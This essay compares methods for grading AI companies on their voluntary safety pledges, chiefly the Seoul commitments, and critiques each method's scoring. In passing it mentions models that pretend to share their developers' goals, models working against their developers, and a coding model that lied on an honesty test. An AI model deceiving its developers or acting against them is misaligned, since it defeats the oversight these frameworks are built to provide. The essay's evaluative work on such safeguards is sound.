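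When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship. For Microsoft, this was its own small model, Phi-4, rather than the OpenAI models it also offers to customers. Microsoft did not get the point for reporting safety evaluations because the Phi-4 report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, and each recorded a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score for each. They attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and to uncertainty over how it applied to each company.

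They call 75.6% "substantial agreement", which seems generous, since two graders who guess on yes-or-no items will often agree by luck. If both scorers passed about half of the pairs, which is close to the final share, they would agree on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance, would then be about 0.5, which researchers usually call moderate.

The researchers disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators. Their discussions may have settled most of these disagreements well, but the top four companies passed 25, 24, 23 and 22 indicators, so a different team could easily have ranked them in another order. The researchers also developed their criteria as they scored, partly in response to disagreements, so they had seen much of the evidence before the criteria were final.

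Wang and colleagues describe no step at which companies could check or contest their scores. They did read eight companies' published accounts of how they were keeping the commitments, and rejected some of the claims. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the graders gave points for information sharing only when it went beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program but didn't say that it covered its AI systems, so it got no point either.

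An earlier check relied on the companies' replies. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers. Combining the two methods would probably have been better than using either alone, since a company can correct a grader's mistakes about its practices and the grader can ask the company for proof.

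### The results

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence closed. The average was about 53%. (The two versions of the paper give slightly different figures, from 52% to 54%.)

The table shows each commitment's average, calculated from the published scores. The last column compares each commitment with AGORA's copy of the Seoul preamble, because many of the indicators depend on details that the preamble leaves out.

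| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score | What the Seoul preamble keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Internal and external red-teaming, but only for "severe and novel threats" |
| Information sharing | 4 | 52% | A promise to work toward it, without saying with whom |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | Incentives, with no mention of bounties |
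| Identifying AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Mechanisms that let users tell |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, but not safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | The research, with no mention of children or privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | The use of AI to address them, with no mention of education |

A grader could apply the indicators on model weights and AI-generated content to the Seoul pledge almost unchanged. But the grader would have to drop the indicator on protecting children, because a Seoul signatory that does nothing specific to protect them has not broken any promise in the preamble.

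The highest average, for identifying AI-generated content, is misleading. Of the fourteen companies that scored 100%, eight have flagship models that do not produce audio or images, and the graders gave them the full four points by default. Apple's total for the entire rubric was also four points. Among the companies whose flagship models do produce audio or images, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

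All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for safety standards because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. None passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which requires a sustained initiative covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education and literacy, but OpenAI got no point for it because the graders found that the fund covered only capabilities.

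The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the rest. The graders accepted membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, which accounts for part of this gap, but those two are worth less than 7 percentage points, so most of the gap has other causes. The seven companies that signed first also did better, averaging 69% against about 44% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices were a better fit for the commitments. That is plausible, but if so, high scores are weak evidence that the pledge changed what companies did.

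Every indicator counts equally in the total, so public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than three times the weight of third-party reporting, with two. If each commitment counted equally instead, Microsoft would score about 74% and Google about 72%, which would reverse their order.

### Secrecy or neglect

Security for model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and Wang and colleagues report that eleven companies scored 0%. Both figures count Palantir as a zero, but the researchers' detailed tables give it all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. With those points, the average is 23% and ten companies have a zero.

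The indicators are cybersecurity specific to model weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company could do all of this and still score 0 if it published nothing about it. The pledge did not require it to publish anything, and the separate commitment on public reporting does not cover security. The company may also have a good reason not to publish, because describing its defences could help a thief.

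The graders gave zeros for different reasons, none of which shows that a company protected its weights badly. For Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI, they found nothing relevant. Cohere states that it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to authorised employees who need it, but the graders wanted a statement about weights in particular. IBM and Nvidia sell security services but don't clearly disclose that they apply the same practices to their own models. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had given no evidence that it was doing so. Meta also releases the weights of its Llama models to the public, so the promise to protect "unreleased" weights applies to its flagship only until the release date.

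Secrecy does not justify all of the zeros, however. At least one company passed each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without weakening their security. A brief disclosure can be enough to pass. Anthropic, the only developer to pass on insider threats, passed because its policy indicates that it has a program for them. Outsiders learned very little about how well that program works, so a 1 and a 0 on this indicator are about equally weak evidence of how good a company's security is.

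Graders of the Seoul pledge have the same problem, because paragraph VII lets companies withhold details that would increase risk if disclosed. A company could therefore comply fully and still score 0 if graders rely on public evidence.

### How to write a pledge that can be scored

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate future pledges.

A commitment should state precisely what its goal is and what evidence would show that a company had achieved it. The White House text, for example, does not specify how much red-teaming is enough or what protecting children involves. Governments could put such details in an appendix to keep the main text readable. The Seoul text is better in one respect, since it requires thresholds that people can assess, but it has no comparable test for "sufficient resources" or "robust" security.

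The White House obtained essentially the same promises from OpenAI, which develops frontier models, and from Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models. Wang and colleagues would prefer commitments written for each company, or for each role in the AI supply chain. They cite a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft have different obligations because they run different platforms. The Seoul commitments apply the same eight paragraphs to every signatory.

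Companies should make their compliance publicly verifiable, for instance by publishing a report six months after signing that explains what they have done about each commitment. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's voluntary commitments alongside the actions it has taken, but add that such a page does not prove that the actions are sufficient.

They also want these reports to show whether the pledge changed what companies did, which their own rubric can't measure. All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting their models' capabilities, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to advertise those capabilities and would probably have reported them anyway. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul don't show what changed either, because they are mostly plans. A report on what each company did before and after signing would give graders much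 better evidence.

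## The GovAI rubric: seven criteria graded A to F

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published a rubric at GovAI in which graders judge seven broad qualities of a safety framework and give each a letter from A to F. Wang and colleagues instead checked whether each company had done 30 specific things. The GovAI rubric appeared five months before the Seoul deadline, when most signatories had not yet published a framework, so Alaga and colleagues could not base it on what frameworks usually contain. They wrote it for governments, academics and civil society groups to use as the frameworks came out.

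### Effectiveness, adherence and assurance

The seven criteria fall into three categories. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Adherence covers whether the company will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can judge both.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework, if followed, would keep risks acceptable | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
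| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it would still work if risks changed or a safeguard failed | Safety margins; redundancies; stress-testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Whether the company can realistically keep its commitments | Difficulty of the commitments; competence of the developer; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Whether staff are likely to follow the framework | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
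| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the people who carry it out are able to do so | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the framework and the reasons for it | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether outsiders examine the framework and how the company applies it | Expert review; audits |

Some of these categories closely match the three Seoul outcomes. Empowerment, for example, largely overlaps with the promise in paragraph VI to assign sufficient resources. External scrutiny matches less closely, because a company that involves no outsiders can still comply with paragraph VIII but would deserve a poor grade from GovAI.

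The biggest difference is that none of the 21 indicators specifically covers the presence of thresholds or a halt commitment, which are the core of the Seoul text. A grader would consider them only as part of a broader judgement, mainly under credibility. A framework could therefore contain every element the companies promised and still get an F for credibility if the thresholds were far too high. The rubric is a poor tool for checking whether a company kept the Seoul pledge, but it can be used to judge the quality of the resulting document, which most people would want to know next.

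### What the letters mean

The six grades run from A, the "gold standard", to F, "substandard". Each grade depends on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the harm that a failure could cause. A framework gets an A if it satisfies the criterion more or less completely, leaves little to improve, and reflects proportionate effort. It gets an F if it falls badly short on all three.

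The three judgements usually agree, but they can differ when the science is immature. Developers don't yet have reliable ways to control a highly capable model that works against them, so a company's plan for this risk could be as good as anyone's and still be unlikely to succeed. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Even the combined best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39% on the study's criteria for risk analysis and evaluation. A grader might give the same company a B when comparing it with what is currently possible, but an E when comparing it with what safety requires.

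The tiers take account of the stakes, so the same text can also deserve different grades at different companies. Two pages on biological weapons may be plenty for a company whose models are weak in biology, but far too little for one whose models can help a scientist fix a failed experiment.

### Grading an invented framework for credibility

Suppose a company called Larch publishes a framework that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if, in a test, it helps novices plan laboratory work substantially more than a search engine does. Larch will then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second model that blocks dangerous answers, and let only 40 employees access the weights. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Larch will then apply "suitable safeguards".

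The first indicator of credibility is causal pathways. For biological weapons, a grader can trace how Larch's safeguards are meant to prevent misuse. The model refuses a novice who asks for help, a filter acts as a backup if the refusal fails, and anyone who wants to remove the filter has to steal the weights first. A grader can't trace these pathways for cyberattacks, because Larch has not specified any safeguards against them.

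Real frameworks also tend to give only part of a pathway. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework the highest score for risk modelling, 41%, partly because it maps the routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The GovAI indicator also requires an explanation of how the company's measures would block those routes.

The second indicator is empirical evidence. Larch reports that outside testers spent 200 hours attacking its biological filter and got past it twice. It has no comparable evidence about cyberattacks. The third indicator is expert opinion. Three biosecurity researchers have reviewed the framework. Two consider the biological safeguards adequate, and one thinks the threshold is too high. Larch did not consult any cybersecurity experts.

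One grader gives Larch a B because she thinks the biological half is unusually strong and Larch could fix the other half by adding a page of specific safeguards. A second grader gives it a D, arguing that a company that cannot explain how it would prevent a major cyberattack has not shown that it would keep risks acceptable, however well it handles biology.

The two graders agree on all the facts about Larch but disagree on its grade, because the rubric doesn't specify how to combine three indicators into one letter, or whether to average across risks or grade the weakest one. They could also disagree about whether two breaches of the filter in 200 hours are reassuring, since that depends on how much risk each considers acceptable. Averaging the two grades would produce a C, which neither grader believes is correct.

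An organiser could prevent some of this by adding rules before grading starts, such as "grade the weakest risk area". But the rules would change the results, and two organisers who chose different rules could not compare their grades.

### Three ways to apply it

Alaga and colleagues suggest three methods for collecting grades: surveys, Delphi studies and audits.

In a **survey**, experts read the framework and grade it on each criterion, and the organiser combines their grades. The experts need only public documents, so a company cannot prevent a survey by refusing to cooperate. This method takes the least work, but still a fair amount. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed run to more than 100 pages, and an expert who graded them all on seven criteria would have to give 84 grades. Busy experts might skim the frameworks or grade a company on its reputation.

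A more serious problem is that public documents are much better evidence for some criteria than for others. Anyone can judge whether a framework is clear, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether staff have good incentives to follow it or whether the safety team has enough autonomy to object to a launch. If a survey asks experts to grade these last two, they will have to rely heavily on guesswork and on what the company writes about itself.

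A **Delphi study** surveys experts in several rounds. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. The experts first answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, changing their answers if they wish. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Some versions add a discussion between rounds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions a proposal that companies use the method to look for types of risk that their frameworks have missed.

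In Larch's case, a second round would help if the first grader had overlooked the missing cyber safeguards, since she would read about them in the second grader's reasons and could lower her grade. It would help less if the two graders disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. Their grades might still converge, because people often shift when they see that they are outliers, but this agreement would not show that the grade was right. The organiser should therefore publish the spread of grades in each round as well as the final average.

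A Delphi study requires the same access as a survey but takes more time. Two rounds would double an expert's 84 grades to 168, and someone has to summarise the experts' reasons between rounds. Experts may also drop out, which matters because few people have the necessary knowledge.

In an **audit**, independent assessors examine the company from the inside. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, which Schuett co-wrote, describes what this could involve. Assessors could read organisation charts and internal reports, interview staff, and inspect monitoring systems and code. This would give them much better evidence on the three adherence criteria than survey respondents have. For example, they could ask members of the safety team whether anyone had overruled them.

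Audits are also the most expensive method. The company pays the assessors' fees, and its managers, staff and lawyers spend time on the process. Some of these costs are the same even for a narrow audit, so smaller companies may be unable to afford one. The company also has to show sensitive information to outsiders, which creates a security risk. The paper cites Benaroch's count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

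Better access doesn't guarantee a more accurate grade. Assessors who want to keep a large client may be too generous, and staff may hide problems because they fear retaliation. It is also hard to find a firm with all the right skills. The paper rates the Big Four accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews but low on knowledge of frontier AI, and gives evaluation firms such as METR the opposite ratings. It suggests the two kinds of firm could work together.

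A compliance review could inform GovAI's grades for adherence, but someone would still have to judge whether the framework is credible and robust. The most contested part of that judgement is how much risk is acceptable, and an auditor has no special advantage in deciding that.

### Six stated limits

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations.

Companies cannot learn from their grades alone how to improve. A company with a D for robustness learns that it has a problem, but not which measures would raise its grade to a B. Graders could explain this in written reasons, so an organiser should probably require them.

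Many of the criteria are difficult to measure objectively, as the disagreement over Larch illustrates. Graders also need expertise in AI safety, and many of the people who have it work for the companies or have worked with them, so an organiser has to choose between a small panel and one with conflicts of interest.

The list of criteria may be incomplete. A grader who notices an important flaw that fits none of the seven has nowhere to record it.

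The middle tiers are hard to tell apart. Most graders could probably distinguish an A from an F, but to choose between a C and a D they must decide whether a framework has "some" or "a lot" of room for improvement. Merging tiers would make graders agree more often, but it would also hide smaller improvements from one version of a framework to the next.

The last limitation is that the rubric doesn't weight its criteria. This matters because some of them can conflict. A framework that requires almost nothing would get an F for credibility but could get an A for feasibility, because it is easy to follow. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework would average 4.3 with As on the other five criteria. That is slightly better than a B, although the company could follow the framework perfectly and still cause a catastrophe. Publishing the seven grades separately, or capping the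 overall grade at the credibility grade, would be more informative.

### Use since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a full set of GovAI grades for a real framework. Alaga and colleagues graded only hypothetical frameworks, to illustrate the method. In a December 2025 review of the field, Stelling and colleagues listed the rubric as one of two that researchers had proposed but not applied. The other, by Titus, also dates from 2024 and has nine criteria, including clarity and robustness.

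The GovAI rubric provides no evidence about how good any company's framework is, though some readers have assumed it does. Pistillo writes that experts "have given low grades" to existing frameworks and cites the rubric alongside the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, which did grade real companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing in practice to GovAI's survey. Experts give companies letter grades, and the institute averages them. The resemblance does not show that the rubric influenced the index. The institute's review of related work does not mention the rubric, and the index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI.

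In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues build on GovAI's case for grading. They also argue that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to claim that it is impractical. But they replace GovAI's broad criteria with more specific ones, objecting that a term like "robustness" identifies an important property without specifying which practices would achieve it.

This criticism is fair if the purpose is to tell a company what to fix or to get two graders to agree, but less convincing if it is to judge whether a framework would work. Stelling and colleagues admit that a company could score well on their criterion for capability thresholds while setting those thresholds too high to catch dangerous capabilities before deployment. A GovAI grader who noticed this could give the company a lower grade for credibility.

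Stelling and colleagues nevertheless expect that frameworks with high scores on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics such as GovAI's. That may be true of most frameworks, since a company that documents its risk management in detail has probably thought about it carefully. But a detailed framework with lax thresholds would be an exception, and nobody seems to have tested the expectation by grading the same frameworks with both rubrics.

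## The Midas Project's report card on the Seoul signatories

The watchdog group The Midas Project graded the signatories with its own method instead of GovAI's rubric. On 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit, its executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker on the forum LessWrong. The tracker is a website with a report card on each company's policy. It covered the sixteen original signatories but not the four companies that had just joined.

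The Midas Project is a non-profit, founded in early 2024, that runs campaigns as well as grading companies. Most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. According to its home page, when it finds a company backtracking on safety, it documents the gap and publicly presses the company to fix it. Its grades could still be fair, but its campaigning gives readers more reason to want to see how it reached them.

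### The results

The Midas Project (2025) summarised the results in a press release nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to "publicly fulfill every component" of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The group criticised all the companies' risk thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete. It credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with covering dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

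The release has no company-by-company list. A secondhand table of the tracker's verdicts has six companies that fulfilled the pledge, four that partly fulfilled it and six that did not. That fits the release, since the last two groups add up to ten. It also fits what METR found in late 2025. The six companies at the bottom of the table are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These are the four original signatories that METR listed without a framework, plus the two whose documents it treated as a separate case. They are probably also the six companies with an F, because The Midas Project would have had little or nothing to grade. (Whether it is fair to fail a company that has no frontier model is a separate question.)

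If so, the F for these six companies just repeats the verdict, and the letter grades are informative only for the other ten, whose frameworks differ in quality.

### Keeping the promise and writing a good policy

The verdict shows whether a company did what it promised in Seoul, while the grade rates the quality of its policy. Johnston wrote that the grade also reflects how the company had carried out the policy, where he had evidence.

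A grader has good reason to report both. When the companies made the pledge, Stein-Perlman complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them, and just divided companies into those with a safety plan and those without one. A verdict alone would encourage this habit, because it groups a careful framework with a careless one if both have the required parts.

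Six companies fulfilled every component, but no company got a grade above B-, so even those six got mediocre grades at best. Anthropic was presumably one of them, since it had the highest grade.

The release does not explain Anthropic's B-, but Johnston's later comments on the company's policy show how a framework can have all the right parts and still disappoint. A few months after the deadline, he examined a newer version, which had a threshold for models that can automate AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to apply a set of security and deployment safeguards called ASL-3 and make a written case that the model was not pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic had already put ASL-3 in place for other reasons, so by Johnston's reading a model could cross the threshold without triggering any further protection against misuse.

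He also thought the threshold was too high, and would have preferred one at the level where a model can complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. An earlier version of the policy had treated that level only as a checkpoint. The lower threshold would have given Anthropic some practice applying its safeguards before it had to deal with an endless supply of automated researchers. A checklist would miss both problems, since the policy has a threshold and specifies what happens when a model reaches it.

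### How much of the method is public

The Midas Project says on its home page that the tracker assesses progress on "five key components", but it does not list them there or in the press release. They may be the five paragraphs under Outcome 1, which cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, the process to follow when a threshold is reached, and continued investment. If so, the verdicts would leave out the promises on internal governance and transparency.

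The release and the home page also do not explain how the components relate to the letter grades. Missing a component did not automatically mean failure, since at least four of the companies that fell short avoided an F. No company got an A, so the group did not grade on a curve that gives the best company top marks.

It also seems that a company could fulfil the thresholds component with a vague threshold. The Midas Project criticised thresholds as vague across all the companies, but still found that six had fulfilled everything. This is more lenient than the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A strict grader who also found the thresholds vague could have failed all sixteen companies.

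In its later count, METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment in Meta's framework but not in Amazon's. Yet the secondhand table lists Amazon among the companies that fulfilled the pledge, while The Midas Project named Meta among those that fell short. Meta may have missed a component unrelated to halting, or the two organisations may have read the same passages differently. It is impossible to tell without the reasons for each verdict.

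Johnston advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take", and he asked people to report anything that surprised them. He wrote that he had made the tracker himself, and he did not mention a second grader. One person's letter grades are likely to be even less stable than the yes-or-no scores of Wang and colleagues, whose two graders often disagreed. The difference between a B- and a C+ therefore means little, but the finding that many companies had no policy doesn't depend on fine judgements.

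Johnston concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. He saw little urgency or rigour in the hoped-for race to the top. Another hope is that governments can turn the best practices into law, but he thought the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were, so lawmakers would have little to learn from them.

### Does a framework with escape clauses fulfil the pledge?

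Around the deadline, Johnston also commented on two passages in the latest frameworks from Meta and Google that raise a question any grader of the Seoul pledge has to answer.

In its passage on security, Meta says it will protect a model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston objected that a company could promise anything on those terms, even a million dollars to anyone who asked, because it would never have to pay.

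In its passage, Google argues that some safeguards do much less for society if only one company adopts them. It therefore warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed language in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises for such reasons. The commitments contain no such exception. In AGORA's copy, the only numbered paragraph that makes an allowance for commercial interests is paragraph VII, which lets companies withhold some sensitive information.

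One can argue that it does, because the companies were due to publish a framework with certain contents in February 2025, and both published one. The pledge lets them choose their safeguards, and no company can promise unlimited spending on security. An explicit exception also gives the public fair warning, whereas a company without one may invent an exception when it needs to.

xAI did something like this in 2025, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in The Midas Project's newsletter. In August that year xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

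Gallagher also describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. A grader would reward less candid companies by failing Google for publishing its exception while passing companies that claimed theirs later.

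Strict promises may also bias the tests they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative could be a ruinous pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company that can admit a safeguard is too expensive has less reason to convince itself that the safeguard is unnecessary.

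A clause about what is commercially practicable arguably conflicts with Paragraph IV, which makes no exception for the cost of safeguards or the behaviour of competitors. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets the halt commitment as putting the prevention of emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy, and such a clause allows that pressure to influence the decision.

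An escape clause also lets a company avoid the public explanation that the preamble requires for a change of approach, because the company can do less than its framework describes without revising the framework or telling anyone.

Making a promise depend on competitors also defeats much of the purpose of a joint pledge. Sixteen companies promised the same thing on the same day, which should have given each some assurance about the others. If all sixteen made their frameworks depend on what the rest did, they could all publish frameworks without having to act on them. Conditional promises can work when the condition is precise, for example "we will adopt this safeguard once these three companies do". Google's "may depend" doesn't specify which companies matter, how similar their protocols must be, or what Google would do if they fell short.

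A grader should treat Meta's clause and Google's clause differently. Meta's applies to one kind of safeguard. If adequate security is too expensive and the risk stays above the threshold, Meta's framework can still fulfil the Seoul pledge by having Meta halt, as long as the promise to halt does not also depend on what is commercially practicable. Google's clause covers all of its framework's protocols, including the conditions for halting. A grader should therefore give Google credit for setting thresholds and describing safeguards, but should not count the halt commitment as met.

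This is easier to express in a tracker with separate components than in a single verdict on the whole pledge. It also requires the grader to read the disclaimers at the front of a framework as carefully as the thresholds. Johnston suggested that companies label such passages as non-binding. He compared them to safeguards that Anthropic had once described in advance without committing to them. He still saw value in companies stating their intentions publicly, because this could help turn those standards into law, but he did not consider such statements commitments.

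It is unclear how The Midas Project treated these clauses in its verdicts, because the group did not specify in its release which component Meta had missed or whether Google was among the ten companies that fell short.

### Since February 2025

Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released or revised their policies, but there is little sign that the updates continued. In March 2026 The Midas Project was still describing the tracker on its home page as covering sixteen companies and announcing that the deadline "has now arrived". The group does not appear to have announced any new grades.

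The Midas Project now tracks companies through a separate dashboard, Watchtower, which records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. One entry concerns Google, which promises in its framework to re-evaluate a model after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A dashboard like this can reveal conduct that a report card on documents would miss, but it doesn't give the public a current list of which companies have kept the Seoul pledge.

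Anthropic and xAI have both changed their policies since The Midas Project graded them in 2025. A year after receiving the B-, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. xAI had only a draft when it was graded, which Gallagher describes as consisting largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version six months late, and the latest, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. Anyone who updated the tracker would have to decide whether a late framework can turn xAI's "partial" into "fulfilled", or whether missing the deadline means xAI can no longer keep its promise in full.

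## The AI Safety Index: grades from an expert panel

Unlike The Midas Project's tracker, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on a panel and comes out about twice a year. The first edition appeared in November 2024 and the fourth, called Summer 2026, in July 2026. For that edition, seven experts graded nine companies on subjects ranging from benchmark results to whistleblower protections.

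Adherence to the Seoul pledge is only one of the index's 37 indicators, so the index is not a check on whether companies kept the pledge. That indicator is one of ten in its domain, and there are six domains, so with equal weights it would account for one sixtieth of the overall grade. The panel also graded Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed the pledge. The index is relevant to the Seoul commitments mainly because another domain, Safety Frameworks, covers the kind of document that the signatories promised to publish.

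### Companies, evidence and grading sheets

The institute focuses on the companies with the most capable models. For the Summer 2026 edition, it used the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was continuing its research. Seven of the nine companies are Seoul signatories. The other thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no grade.

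Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company policies, model documentation, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai) answered the survey.

The staff then arranged the evidence into grading sheets, one set for each domain. The sheets define each indicator, explain why it matters and summarise what each company has done. Many also quote the EU's code of practice and laws from California, New York and Illinois. The institute told reviewers to treat these passages as context, not as a scoring key. Each set ends with a short description of what an A, B, C, D or F means in that domain, and a form for grades and comments.

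The summaries spare reviewers from reading thousands of pages, but they give the people who write them considerable influence. Most entries are neutral descriptions with page references, but a few are not. For example, the sheet on existential safety describes Anthropic as "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, a judgement reviewers might have preferred to make themselves.

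### From letters to an overall grade

Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters rather than scoring the indicators separately. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

To do this it converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and a B+ 3.3. The scale continues in the same way down to 0.7 for a D-, and an F is worth 0. Here are Anthropic's grades:

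| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The values add up to 15.3, and dividing by six gives 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The institute probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds each one down to the nearest letter grade only for display. A domain score of 2.6, for example, would appear as a C+, although it is closer to a B-. This would explain why all nine companies have a published score above the average of their printed letters.

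The same rule seems to apply to the overall grades, and it affects the headlines. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost a B- but appears as a C+. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all received an F. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D- and only Mistral would have failed. The institute also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text. For both reasons, the numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades.

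Because the domains count equally, a company can do very badly on its safety framework without lowering its overall score much. If the panel had given Anthropic an F for Safety Frameworks, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped to about 2.2, which is still a C and higher than Google DeepMind's score.

### The Safety Frameworks domain

This domain has four indicators, all of which come from SaferAI's ratings:

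- **Risk identification:** whether the company looks for both known and unknown risks, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it defines how much risk it will accept and turns this into measurable thresholds, each of which triggers a specific safeguard.
- **Risk treatment:** whether it controls access to its models, prevents misuse, produces evidence of safety and monitors whether its safeguards still work.
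- **Risk governance:** whether it has clear owners for each risk, independent oversight, a culture that supports safety and public disclosure.

SaferAI also shared the evidence behind its own ratings, but the panel did all the grading. SaferAI scores 65 criteria, while a reviewer for the index reads much the same material and chooses a single letter grade, so the two methods can rank the same frameworks differently.

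The grading sheet splits the four indicators into thirteen rows, such as "Setting a Risk Tolerance" and "Audit". These rows cover most of what the companies promised in Seoul, including thresholds, safeguards, internal responsibilities and transparency. The halt commitment has no row of its own, and the grade descriptions don't mention it. An A requires a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance. A C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means there is no credible framework.

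| Company | Signed in Seoul | Has a framework | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Overall | Overall, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | D+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | D+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | D | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | F | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | F | D- (0.88) | D |
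| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | F | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | F (0.47) | D |
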